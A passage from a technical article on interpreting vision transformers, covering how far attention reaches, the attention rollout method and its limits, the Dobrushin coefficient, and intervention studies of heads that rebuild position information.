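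Information from six patches away needs at least six attention steps to arrive. With a share of 0.9, the lower end of the typical range in *LT2*, paths with six or more attention steps carry less than 3% of the total weight after 24 layers. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* makes a similar argument about language models in which each token attends only to a window of nearby text. It concludes that the effective range stays close to the width of one window, no matter how many layers the model has.

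This seems to conflict with the strong distant responses in the local version of V-JEPA. The nearest edge tokens are about six patches from the centre. In a model that only averages tokens, repeated short steps within one time slice would also, on average, give the edge tokens no more of the central token than uniform attention does. The ratio above 1 therefore probably depends on something other than averaging. The local heads may add longer vectors, the MLPs may amplify the change, or the global heads may attend mainly to a few tokens other than the central one.

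### Attention rollout

Attention rollout is a way to follow attention through several layers of a real model instead of assuming random steps. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it for text. The method averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer, mixes the result equally with the residual connection, and multiplies the matrices of successive layers:

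$$R = \tilde A^{(L)} \tilde A^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I + A^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ is the averaged attention matrix of layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the sum of the weights of all paths from input token $j$ to output token $i$, where the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

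For example, if both layers of a two-layer model attend only to the patch on the left, rollout gives 25% to the token's own patch, 50% to the patch on its left and 25% to the patch two steps to the left. Each row of $R$ sums to 1, so $R$ can replace a head's weights in the formula for mean attention distance. For tokens away from the edge of the grid, the mean distance in this example is one patch, or 16 pixels. With 12 such layers, it would be six patches.

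Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the prediction changed. In the final layer, the average rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for ordinary attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model trained to recognise positive and negative reviews, they used gradients for the comparison instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for attention weights and 0.13 for rollout.

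#### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it has the same limitations as mean attention distance and carries them through every layer. If a head gives 60% of its attention to a patch with a very short value vector, rollout passes on the full 60%, even though the patch adds little to the head's output. Rollout can also underestimate a token's effect. *Focus Matters* (2026), a study of vision encoders in models that combine images and text, found that tokens that receive little attention can still have a large effect through their value vectors.

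The MLPs are missing as well, although they change how much a head matters. In V-JEPA, the size of the change caused by disabling a head had almost no correlation with the head's importance rank when measured directly after attention (−0.05). When measured after the same layer's MLP, the correlation was −0.21, so heads that caused larger changes tended to rank higher. When Yang and colleagues switched off a layer's MLP, some of that layer's heads moved far up or down the importance ranking.

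The fixed half share for the residual connection can also make a deep model look far more global than it is. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, measures this with the Dobrushin coefficient,

$$\kappa(A) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,j} \sum_k \left| A_{ik} - A_{jk} \right|$$

which compares the two tokens whose attention differs most. A coefficient of 1 means that they attend to entirely different tokens, and 0 means that all tokens have identical attention. For DINOv2-L, the coefficient of the rollout over all 24 layers was 0.0022. According to rollout, then, every output token draws on the input in almost exactly the same proportions.

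If that were true, the patch tokens would be nearly identical and DINOv2-L could not distinguish one part of an image from another, but it does this well. Rola attributes the discrepancy to the assumed residual share and to rollout's omission of value vectors, MLPs and normalisation.

The effect of the residual share is easy to calculate. The coefficient after one layer is at most

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\kappa(A)$$

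where $\alpha$ is again the residual share, and the coefficient of the whole rollout is at most the product of these values. Suppose $\kappa(A)$ is 0.5 in all 24 layers. With a residual share of 0.5, the upper limit is 0.001, so the tokens must become almost identical. With a share of 0.9 it is 0.29, which leaves room for clear differences.

A mean attention distance calculated from a rollout with such a small coefficient is a poor measure of how local or global the heads are. All query patches would have nearly the same weights over the image. If these weights were roughly even, the distance would be close to the uniform baseline, even if many heads were local.

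Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, use rollout to describe how attention spreads, not to explain what causes a model's output. They add that nearly identical rows in the rollout matrix are not evidence that a model has learned anything, since multiplying many attention matrices can produce them anyway. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, describes rollout as lacking a theoretical justification. Disabling heads or changing tokens, as Yang and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence of what causes an output because the result reflects everything the model does between input and output.

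### Heads that rebuild position information

In their October 2026 study of position encoding, Mannes and colleagues also combined interventions with attention distance. They switched off the rotations in the first six layers of four rotary models and left them on in the last six. The last six layers rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. To measure this structure, they shuffled the contents of the patches and tested whether tokens close together on the grid still had similar vectors. The shuffling ensured that similar image content could not produce the similarity.

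Rotations encode only the offset between two patches, so a model must get a patch's absolute row and column from somewhere else. Mannes and colleagues traced this information mainly to the border of the image. After four layers of the unmodified models, probes correctly identified the row or column of edge patches 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 14% to 56% for patches in the centre. Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the edge. This is consistent with information about the border moving inward over several layers, although the probes do not show its route.

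In all four models, the heads ranked highest for restoring position information ("rebuilding" heads) attended over shorter distances than those ranked highest for supplying it in normal use ("carrying" heads).

| Model | How much nearer the rebuilding heads attended (patches) | As a share of the range between heads |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with a class token | 0.05 | 4% |
| Small model with the same training recipe | 0.19 | 18% |
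| DINOv3, Base size | 0.87 | 41% |
| Base model with one register | 0.64 | 80% |

The rebuilding heads also had lower attention entropy in every model, but each group contained only one or two heads, and the distances came from 64 images. If both directions were equally likely, four independent models would all agree by chance one time in eight. Mannes and colleagues therefore report only the direction of the difference and write that these statistics "do not explain what the rebuilding heads compute".

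The study's definition of a head makes the comparison harder to interpret. The study treats head 6, for example, as one unit across several layers, although the heads with that number share no parameters. The ranking of "carrying" heads depends on the first four layers, but the study measured the attention distances of both groups in the last six. The distances reported for the "carrying" heads therefore come from different heads than the ones used to rank them.

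The interventions give clearer evidence that the rebuilding heads matter. In the three models with a classifier, when the early rotations were also off, switching off the top rebuilding head's rotations lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points, more than for any other head. In the otherwise unmodified models, it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. A head can thus be important mainly when another part of the model has failed, and its attention distance in normal use would not reveal this. Mannes and colleagues suggest switching off rotations for single heads in single layers, which would also let researchers compare each head's effect with its own attention distance.
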